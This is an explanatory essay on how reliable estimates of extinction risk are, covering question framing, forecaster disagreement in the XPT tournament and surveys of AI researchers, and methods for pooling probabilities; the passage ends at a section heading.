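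MacKay describes a score designed for forecasting exceptional events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who gives probability q always receives 1 − q. If an earthquake happens, the score also includes ln q, a negative number that acts as a penalty. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the usual reward by about a tenth, but reduces the penalty after an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. The rule is proper, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe, but researchers still have to wait for earthquakes to find out who was accurate.

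### How people judge small probabilities

People seldom get useful feedback on very small probabilities, and psychologists have found that people handle such probabilities inconsistently. Researchers have known since the 1970s that people tend to neglect near-zero probabilities when nobody mentions them, but overweight them once a question brings them to mind. Karger and colleagues call this a "Heisenberg effect" because measuring the belief changes it. A survey about human extinction has to bring extinction to mind, so it may inflate the answers. The answers can also depend on whether the survey asks for percentages or odds.

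People also avoid the ends of the probability scale. Han and Budescu (2022) review two explanations in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. If the right answer is 1%, a forecaster can err upward by many points but downward by only one, so random errors push the average up. Forecasters may also move towards 50% because they feel they lack information.

This seems to conflict with the Good Judgment Project's results, where raising the lowest forecasts improved the logarithmic scores of the pool as a whole. But random error can produce both patterns. It makes the average forecast too high for events with a true probability of 1%. Yet some forecasts of 1% will be for events with a true probability of 5% that the forecaster underestimated, so events forecast at 1% may well happen more than 1% of the time. We therefore can't conclude that a particular person's forecast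 of 1% is too high just because people tend to overestimate rare events.

Researchers sometimes correct for compression by multiplying the log odds of each forecast by γ. Values above 1 move forecasts towards 0% or 100%. With γ at 1.5, a forecast of 10% becomes 3.6% and one of 1% becomes 0.1%. Han and Budescu report that values above 1 improved combined forecasts in a large geopolitical tournament, though values below 1 worked better in some cases. Nobody has enough resolved forecasts to estimate the right γ for existential risks, and a modest change in γ can change a 1% estimate tenfold.

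People tend to overprice unlikely events even when money is at stake. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found that low-priced contracts on Kalshi, a US prediction market, won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees. Their study covered more than 300,000 contracts. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) found the same kind of bias in an earlier set of markets, and it was significant for events further in the future. Some buyers may enjoy long shots, so the prices need not match what people believe. Still, a 2% market price for a distant catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is as high as 2%.

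*A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reanalyses eleven datasets in which people judged how often 41 causes of death occur. The true frequencies span five orders of magnitude. The answers were noisy enough that a researcher could recover roughly where a belief lies, but not finer detail. The paper treats this noise as an upper limit for its own purposes, since recalling facts about 41 causes of death is harder than comparing one's own beliefs. Estimating existential risk, though, is close to the harder task, because people must judge an unfamiliar quantity on an enormous scale.

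*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes a proposal for a more direct test by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT. The institute would check whether top forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the truth. It also considered asking people whether a risk is larger or smaller than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Simulations could provide the thousands of rare events that a test like F's and G's needs. However, a person who learns to judge rare events in a simulation may be no better at judging the chance of nuclear war.

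Karger and colleagues also suggest breaking an unlikely event into a chain of conditional steps, so that forecasters don't have to judge a tiny probability directly. For example, five steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in 100,000. People have more practice judging probabilities the size of each step, but errors multiply along the chain. If a forecaster says 15% at every step when the correct figure is 10%, the final estimate is 7.6 times too high.

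### What other fields learn from rare disasters

Some fields can estimate the probability of rare events without waiting for many of them, for example by recording how large each event was instead of only whether it crossed a threshold. A gust of 85 km/h is useful evidence about the danger of gusts above 90 km/h, but it looks the same as a calm day in a yes-or-no record. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, trained two kinds of model to predict high winds and heavy rain in southeastern France. Models trained on actual wind speeds and rainfall did better than models trained only on whether a threshold had been exceeded, and their relative advantage grew as exceedances became rarer.

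Estimates of asteroid risk use a similar idea. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture worldwide. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact. Researchers couldn't check such a number by counting large impacts over a human lifetime. They can check the same model's predictions of smaller impacts, but the extrapolation to large ones could still be wrong.

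Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear reactor accident by combining estimates of how often each component fails. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have since operated for a total of roughly 20,000 years, so at that rate we would expect about one accident. There have been three famous ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (where three cores melted). Three accidents would be only about three times as likely if the true rate were one in 5,000 as if it were one in 20,000, so even decades of experience across hundreds of reactors can't clearly distinguish between rates that differ by a factor of four. The comparison is also imperfect because the study examined American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

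The Space Shuttle provides a clearer test. After the *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two were lost. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers were right, and 39% if the engineers were. But we can't tell from the flights whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 50, since the chance of exactly two losses is 24% in the first case and 25% in the second.

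*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the *Challenger* disaster to defend acting on rough estimates of AI risk. It argues that the engineers who warned about the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either, so the two cases differ only in degree. That is a fair point about how people first arrive at an estimate. The difference matters more for checking one, because the shuttle's eventual record of two failures in 135 flights showed that the managers' figure was wrong by orders of magnitude, and we will never have a comparable record for extinction.

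### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A calculated probability can be extremely small when the theory is good. Lotteries depend on people being able to calculate chances below one in a million. But Ord and colleagues point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

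P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The reader's total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report's figure were two in a billion, that total would rise by only about 0.1%. Nearly all of the total comes from the reader's two guesses, so even the first digit of the report's estimate hardly affects it.

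A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. These rates come from fields very different from the physics of global catastrophes, and most of the errors would not overturn a paper's conclusion. They are useful mainly as evidence that a one-in-a-billion chance of error is implausible.

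Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds. The calculation may be wrong, as when a mix-up between metric and imperial units destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999. The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Or the underlying theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

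Particle colliders are the paper's main example. Some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth. A safety analysis estimated the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about thirty steps. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument contained a mistake. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis relied partly on the Earth's survival, but observers will always find that their planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. After correcting for this, they put the risk lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X | not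 A), may be very small.

Some physicists have suggested far smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose there were a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was. The risk would still be 10⁻¹⁸, which is at least 10²² times Mangano's figure.

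One objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for estimates in the middle of the scale, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall very little and rise a great deal. Another objection is that no argument is certain, so the extra risk can never be eliminated. They reply that independent arguments can reduce it. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case, for example, had three. First, any black holes it produced should evaporate. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, those produced by cosmic rays would already have harmed the Earth. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

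This argument might also be flawed. But even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and that readers should take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, the overall probability is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

Choosing a value for P(X | not A) is harder. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so anyone who makes the correction must use judgment. The correction gives a good reason to distrust a calculated probability of one in a billion, but the one in a million that replaces it is only a rough guess.

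For larger estimates, the correction can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose a researcher's main argument gives a 12% chance of extinction, but the researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is unsound. The overall estimate is 9.9% if the risk in that case is 5%, and 14.4% if it is 20%. To defend 12% over 14%, the researcher would need a fairly precise idea of how likely extinction is if the argument is unsound.

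## How much does the number depend on how the question is asked?

The same people can give very different probabilities of extinction depending on the format of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's staff were surprised to find this when they surveyed members of the public alongside the XPT. The 912 participants were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's results with the institute. When the institute asked for percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

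In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute showed participants ten probabilities for comparison. These included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Participants then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

| Event by 2100 | Median percentage | Median "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
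|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The 750,000-fold gap for extinction is more than 19 bits on the log-odds scale, compared with 3.5 bits between 1% and 10%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this gap as proof that wording can bias answers enormously.

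### Which format misleads?

The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of them moved the answers. One reader who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* thought that asking for a percentage makes people think of numbers from 1 to 99, whereas odds remind them of lotteries. Another suspected that the list of rare events had moved the answers, and proposed separating the two effects by showing some people rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others common events as odds (1 in 6 for a die landing on five).

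I would not trust either median.

Spread over the 78 years to 2100, 1 in 15 million is about 1 in 1.2 billion per year. That is close to the expert estimate Ord and colleagues cite for a large asteroid impact, so anyone who meant it literally would be assigning almost no additional risk to nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. Both "1 in X" medians are also suspiciously close to one of the examples, the odds of a newborn becoming president.

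The percentages are not much steadier. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. The institute's college graduates had a median of 2% for the same event, date and format, though they were a different kind of sample. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 66% of people called extinction from AI in the next ten years "not at all likely". The share fell to 46% when the period was fifty years, which is easier to reconcile with a median of 15% by 2100.

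Averaging the two estimates doesn't help either, because two standard methods give results that differ by a factor of more than 400. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 17,000.

### What AI researchers said when the wording changed

AI researchers know more about the subject than the public, and the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly tested how much wording affects their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The group ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

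Each respondent received one of three questions about AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was about "future AI advances" in general, one was only about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and one was the general question with a limit of 100 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the exact wordings.

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
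|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the narrower question should not get the higher answer. Yet its median is 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. The medians exaggerate the inconsistency, because researchers favour round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. The shares of researchers who gave answers of 10% or more differ by only four percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The 100-year limit lowered this share, as it should.

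All respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, assuming that someone builds it. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Because this category is broader than extinction and the question assumes that advanced AI is built, one would expect higher answers than to the other questions, but they were slightly lower. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know which outcomes respondents had in mind, and that some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction.

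These differences are tiny compared with the public's 750,000-fold gap. But AI Impacts asked for percentages every time, so its survey could not reveal the same effect. The median may also have stayed at 5% because people say 5% when they think something is unlikely but worth worrying about. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. AI Impacts argues convincingly from this that worried volunteers did not inflate the result, but it also suggests that the number may not reflect much thought.

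Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will outperform people. AI Impacts asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

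Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, describes AI Impacts' occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts told both groups of respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". If reviewers can misread the question this way, some respondents may have too.

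Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two other differences. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first forecast when four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a job so hard to automate, they may have chosen later dates.

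The estimates also depended on whether respondents were asked for probabilities or years. Some were given years and estimated a probability for each, while others were given probabilities and estimated a year for each. For tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second.

These dates affect extinction estimates because a forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2047 has over fifty years of risk to consider before 2100, while one who expects it in 2116 may have none. The change between surveys is easier to trust than the dates. AI Impacts used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so a change in wording can't explain why the 2023 forecast for tasks was 13 years earlier.

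### One name for several events

Surveys have written questions, but in public debate people often give a p(doom) without saying what would count as doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all. It reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These numbers don't show which of the two is more worried about extinction.

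Technical terms also vary in meaning. "X-risk" is normally short for existential risk from any cause, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it to mean extinction by AI alone.

The same forecasters can give estimates several times higher or lower depending on which event they are asked about. The XPT defined a "catastrophe" as more than 10% of people dying within five years. The median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters, compared with 6% and 1% for extinction. When the event is much milder, superforecasters can even give higher estimates than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Asked whether AI would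 cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%.

Conditions matter too. A forecaster may be describing what will happen, or what will happen *if* someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), or what will happen if developers also neglect safety. Imagine a researcher with these beliefs about the period to 2100:

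- There is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 25% chance that developers neglect safety work.
- Superintelligence takes control from humanity in 50% of cases where they neglect it and 10% of cases where they don't.
- A takeover has a 40% chance of killing everyone and a 70% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity.
- Every takeover destroys most of the future's value. Without a takeover, superintelligence still has a 10% chance of doing so, by entrenching a permanent dictatorship.

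For simplicity, suppose that AI causes none of these disasters in any other way. The chance of a takeover given superintelligence is then 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 20%, and the overall chance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 16%. The other figures follow the same way.

| What "doom" means | Overall | If someone builds superintelligence | If developers also neglect safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 6.4% | 8% | 20% |
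| Death of at least 10% of people | 11.2% | 14% | 35% |
| AI takeover | 16% | 20% | 50% |
| Loss of most of the future's value | 22.4% | 28% | 55% |

The researcher could honestly give any of these twelve numbers as a p(doom). The lowest and highest are 4.2 bits apart, about sixteen times the distance between 12% and 14%. If the researcher says 16% in one interview and 20% in the next, listeners may think there is new evidence, when the only change is that the researcher assumed superintelligence in the second answer. A colleague who also says 20%, but means the overall chance of extinction, would appear to agree with the researcher while thinking extinction three times as likely.

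A forecaster can easily avoid most of this confusion by naming the event, the deadline and any conditions in one sentence. Some vagueness would remain, because it is harder to decide whether humanity has lost most of its future's value than to count deaths.

### Do considered answers depend less on wording?

An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in a personal capacity, argued that the percentage format probably distorted the tournament's results less than it distorted the public's answers. Most of the experts already had considered views, so the format would influence them less, and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds.

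That seems right, but it leaves open how much less. Another commenter noted that a six-order-of-magnitude effect could shrink a great deal and still matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' 3% for extinction from AI by four orders of magnitude, the result would be about 1 in 330,000. A LEAP researcher has since said that the panel is testing framing, in a reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, which mainly criticises a question about what percent of panelists will choose each of three scenarios. The researcher regards the 750,000-fold gap as a problem with measuring low probabilities, distinct from ordinary effects of phrasing.

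AI Impacts doubts that its respondents' 5% stands for a tiny probability. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant minuscule chances. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, but a weaker one against the possibility that people had no particular number in mind until the format suggested one, which probably happened to many of the college graduates.

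AI Impacts also observes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who had not. If the 5% figure were an artefact that disappeared on reflection, the researchers who had thought more should have given lower probabilities. The comparison is suggestive, but people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to think about it a lot.

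If changing the format of a question can change someone's answer by a factor of hundreds of thousands, we can't infer even the order of magnitude of what they believe from that answer. But this limit applies to people answering an unfamiliar question on the spot. Suppose an expert has worked out that 3% means 1 in 33, has noticed that this is about three times a person's lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, and still stands by it. The expert may be badly wrong about the risk, but the college graduates' answers are no reason to think that the 3% is uninformative.

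Switching to odds on a retest would also make it harder for someone to repeat their earlier answer of 14% just by remembering it. An answer of 1 in 7 would match, but if they said 1 in 10, the extra four percentage points in their first answer probably came from the percentage format.

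## How far apart are the estimates, and does debate narrow the gap?

An expert may put the risk at 3% after careful thought, while someone equally careful puts it at 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT partly to test whether several months of debate would bring such estimates closer together.

### The tournament

The institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who took part between June and October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made their own forecasts, then joined online teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later also argued with the other group. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

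For questions up to 2030, the institute could wait for the answers and reward accuracy. For questions about later dates, it rewarded people for correctly predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

The table shows the final median forecasts. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported those for AI, and the institute's own team reported those for nuclear weapons. "Extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of people within five years. In the AI and nuclear weapons rows, the experts are specialists in that field, about 30 for AI and only 13 for nuclear weapons.

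| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Distance in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2.0 | 1.1 |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed much more about AI than about nuclear war, but the ratio between their estimates is almost as large for nuclear extinction as for AI extinction. Their estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons will kill a tenth of humanity differ only by a factor of two, so much of the disagreement must be about what would follow such a catastrophe. As a rough guide, dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a 7% chance that a nuclear catastrophe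 leads to extinction for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters. This fits the teams' written arguments, in which the institute's team reports strong disagreement about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

The institute left pandemics out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Superforecasters estimated these risks in a survey afterwards, without the months of team debate behind the other forecasts. Their median estimates were 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens and 0.0018% for extinction from natural ones.

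Medians don't show most of the disagreement between individuals. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, gives the spread of all participants' forecasts as annual risks. Over the whole period to 2100, the estimates for AI extinction run from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. That range spans about 19 bits, roughly the same amount the college graduates' median moved when the institute changed the question's format.

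### Why so few people changed their minds

Morris writes that the institute had expected discussion to bring the forecasts closer together. On the questions where participants disagreed most, such as extinction from AI, their forecasts were nearly as far apart at the end as at the start.

Some participants blame the format. In comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalls that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss disagreements properly. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But a better format may not have helped much. The institute's research director says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a smaller project with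 closer discussion also produced very little convergence.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the results published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because the outcomes were less likely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

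The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias. Someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. It is harder to explain with such a belief why someone would overestimate how many people agree with them.

Even ideal reasoners can share evidence without their estimates getting closer. Suppose an expert at 3% and a superforecaster at 0.38% both learn something that they agree is twice as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. Each doubles their odds, moving to 5.8% and 0.76%. Their odds still differ by a factor of about eight, or 3 bits, and the gap in percentage points has grown. To get closer, they would have to reinterpret the evidence they already had or treat the other person's opinion as evidence.

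Both groups had reasonable grounds not to defer to the other, though these don't show which group is right. 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters could suspect that the experts were worried about existential risk before they became experts. The experts could reply that the superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, which may not be much evidence of how well they can forecast to 2100.

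### Different panels, different numbers

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP's panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, as the XPT defined the term. Panelists gave separate answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

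| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. Even the 10% for rapid progress is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the lower figure probably comes from the institute asking different people, not from experts becoming less worried. The XPT's AI experts were about 30 people willing to spend months debating existential risks.

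People who work on preventing existential catastrophes give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean was 34%. Most people who think the risk is tiny would not have been invited, and the published figures include only those who agreed to share their answers. The estimates also cover permanent disempowerment, which is easier to bring about than extinction. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10%.

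Even these like-minded people disagreed widely. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, a gap of 2.6 bits, which is almost the same as the gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters on extinction.

Famous individuals are even further apart. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%. They are a selected sample, since journalists have more reason to quote someone at 0% or 99% than someone at 4%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people seek them out. Either way, a survey's median depends on how many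 safety specialists the organisers recruit.

Experts and superforecasters also disagree about the risk of nuclear war, even though people have lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years. Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant reported spending nine hours on the study's two surveys. The median expert estimated a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1%.

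The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the XPT, where the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance of nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That is about 800 million people, eighty times the death toll in the 1% forecast, so it should be much less likely, and an extra five years can't plausibly make up the difference. The two panels had different participants and answered at different times. But if changing the panel affects the estimate more than an eightyfold increase in deaths does, we can't learn much about nuclear war from the digits after the decimal point in 1.83%.

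### The spread and the second digit

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another of the institute's projects, in which a group concerned about AI put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. These estimates are 7.7 bits apart. If the concerned group raised its estimate from 20% to 22%, the estimate would move by 0.17 bits, about one forty-fourth of that distance.

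The change might still be well founded. A reader who can't tell which group to believe, and so weights them equally, would see their estimate rise from 10.1% to 11.1%. But if that reader also trusted the concerned group slightly less than before, giving it 45% of the weight instead of 50%, the estimate would be back at about 10%. Few people know how much they trust a group of forecasters to within five percentage points.

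Some published figures may not match any forecaster's answer. The XPT's 2.13% for an AI catastrophe is the median of 88 superforecasters' answers. The median of an even number of answers is halfway between the middle two, so if those two differed, no superforecaster in the group answered 2.13%.

### Does pooling rescue the digits?

Combining many estimates can give a better number than most individuals would. Suppose five forecasters say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. Their mean is 21% and their median is 5%. A third method is the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This is equivalent to averaging the log odds, and it gives 5.3%.

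The methods also respond differently when one person changes their mind:

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.01% | 21.2% | 5% | 3.4% |
| 80% becomes 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |

If the most optimistic forecaster's estimate drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than a third. Anyone who uses the geometric mean therefore needs to know which figure the forecaster meant, and people are especially bad at distinguishing probabilities that small.

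Which method is right depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them has the correct model and we have no idea which, we should give each a one-in-five chance of being right, which makes the overall probability the mean, 21%. If all five are trying to estimate the same quantity and making random errors, equally likely in either direction on the log-odds scale, the geometric mean of odds is more sensible and the answer is about 5%.

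The choice of averaging method matters as much with real forecasts. For AI extinction, Grilo calculated a mean annual risk of 0.120%, a median of 0.0129% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.00548%. If these risks stayed constant, they would add up to about 9%, 1% and 0.4% by 2100. Grilo first had to remove the people who answered zero, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers.

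Suppose we settle on averaging the log odds. How accurate is the result? Let each forecaster's error have a standard deviation of σ bits, and let the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The average of n forecasters then has an error with variance

σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n).

If σ is 2 bits and the forecasters' errors are independent, the average of a hundred forecasts has a standard error of 0.2 bits. For an average of 5%, one standard error either way covers 4.4% to 5.7%, so the first digit is roughly right and the second is doubtful. If the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.25, the standard error is about 1 bit and the range is 2.6% to 9.5%. The average is then about as accurate as one from four independent forecasters, and adding a million more people would hardly help because shared errors don't average out.

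Existential risk forecasters probably make many of the same errors. They have often read the same books, and the XPT's question documents listed earlier estimates, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-a-thousand chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120. Nearly everyone also answers in percentages, which may push all the numbers in the same direction. Debate could make the remaining errors more alike, so if the XPT's teams had converged, their agreement would have seemed like stronger evidence than it was.

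We can't detect an error that all forecasters share by looking at the spread of their forecasts, since the error moves them all together. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* was surprised that the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval for extinction was only about twice the lower end. Another commenter explained that the interval describes what the median superforecaster would say, and doesn't include each forecaster's own uncertainty. The interval would be just as narrow if all superforecasters were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

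Averaging can also mislead when nobody has made an error. Suppose two people both start from 5%, and each then discovers a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds. Both will estimate 13.6%, so any average of their estimates will also be 13.6%. But the average ignores the fact that they had different reasons. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and estimate 32%.

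### Noise or different models of the world?

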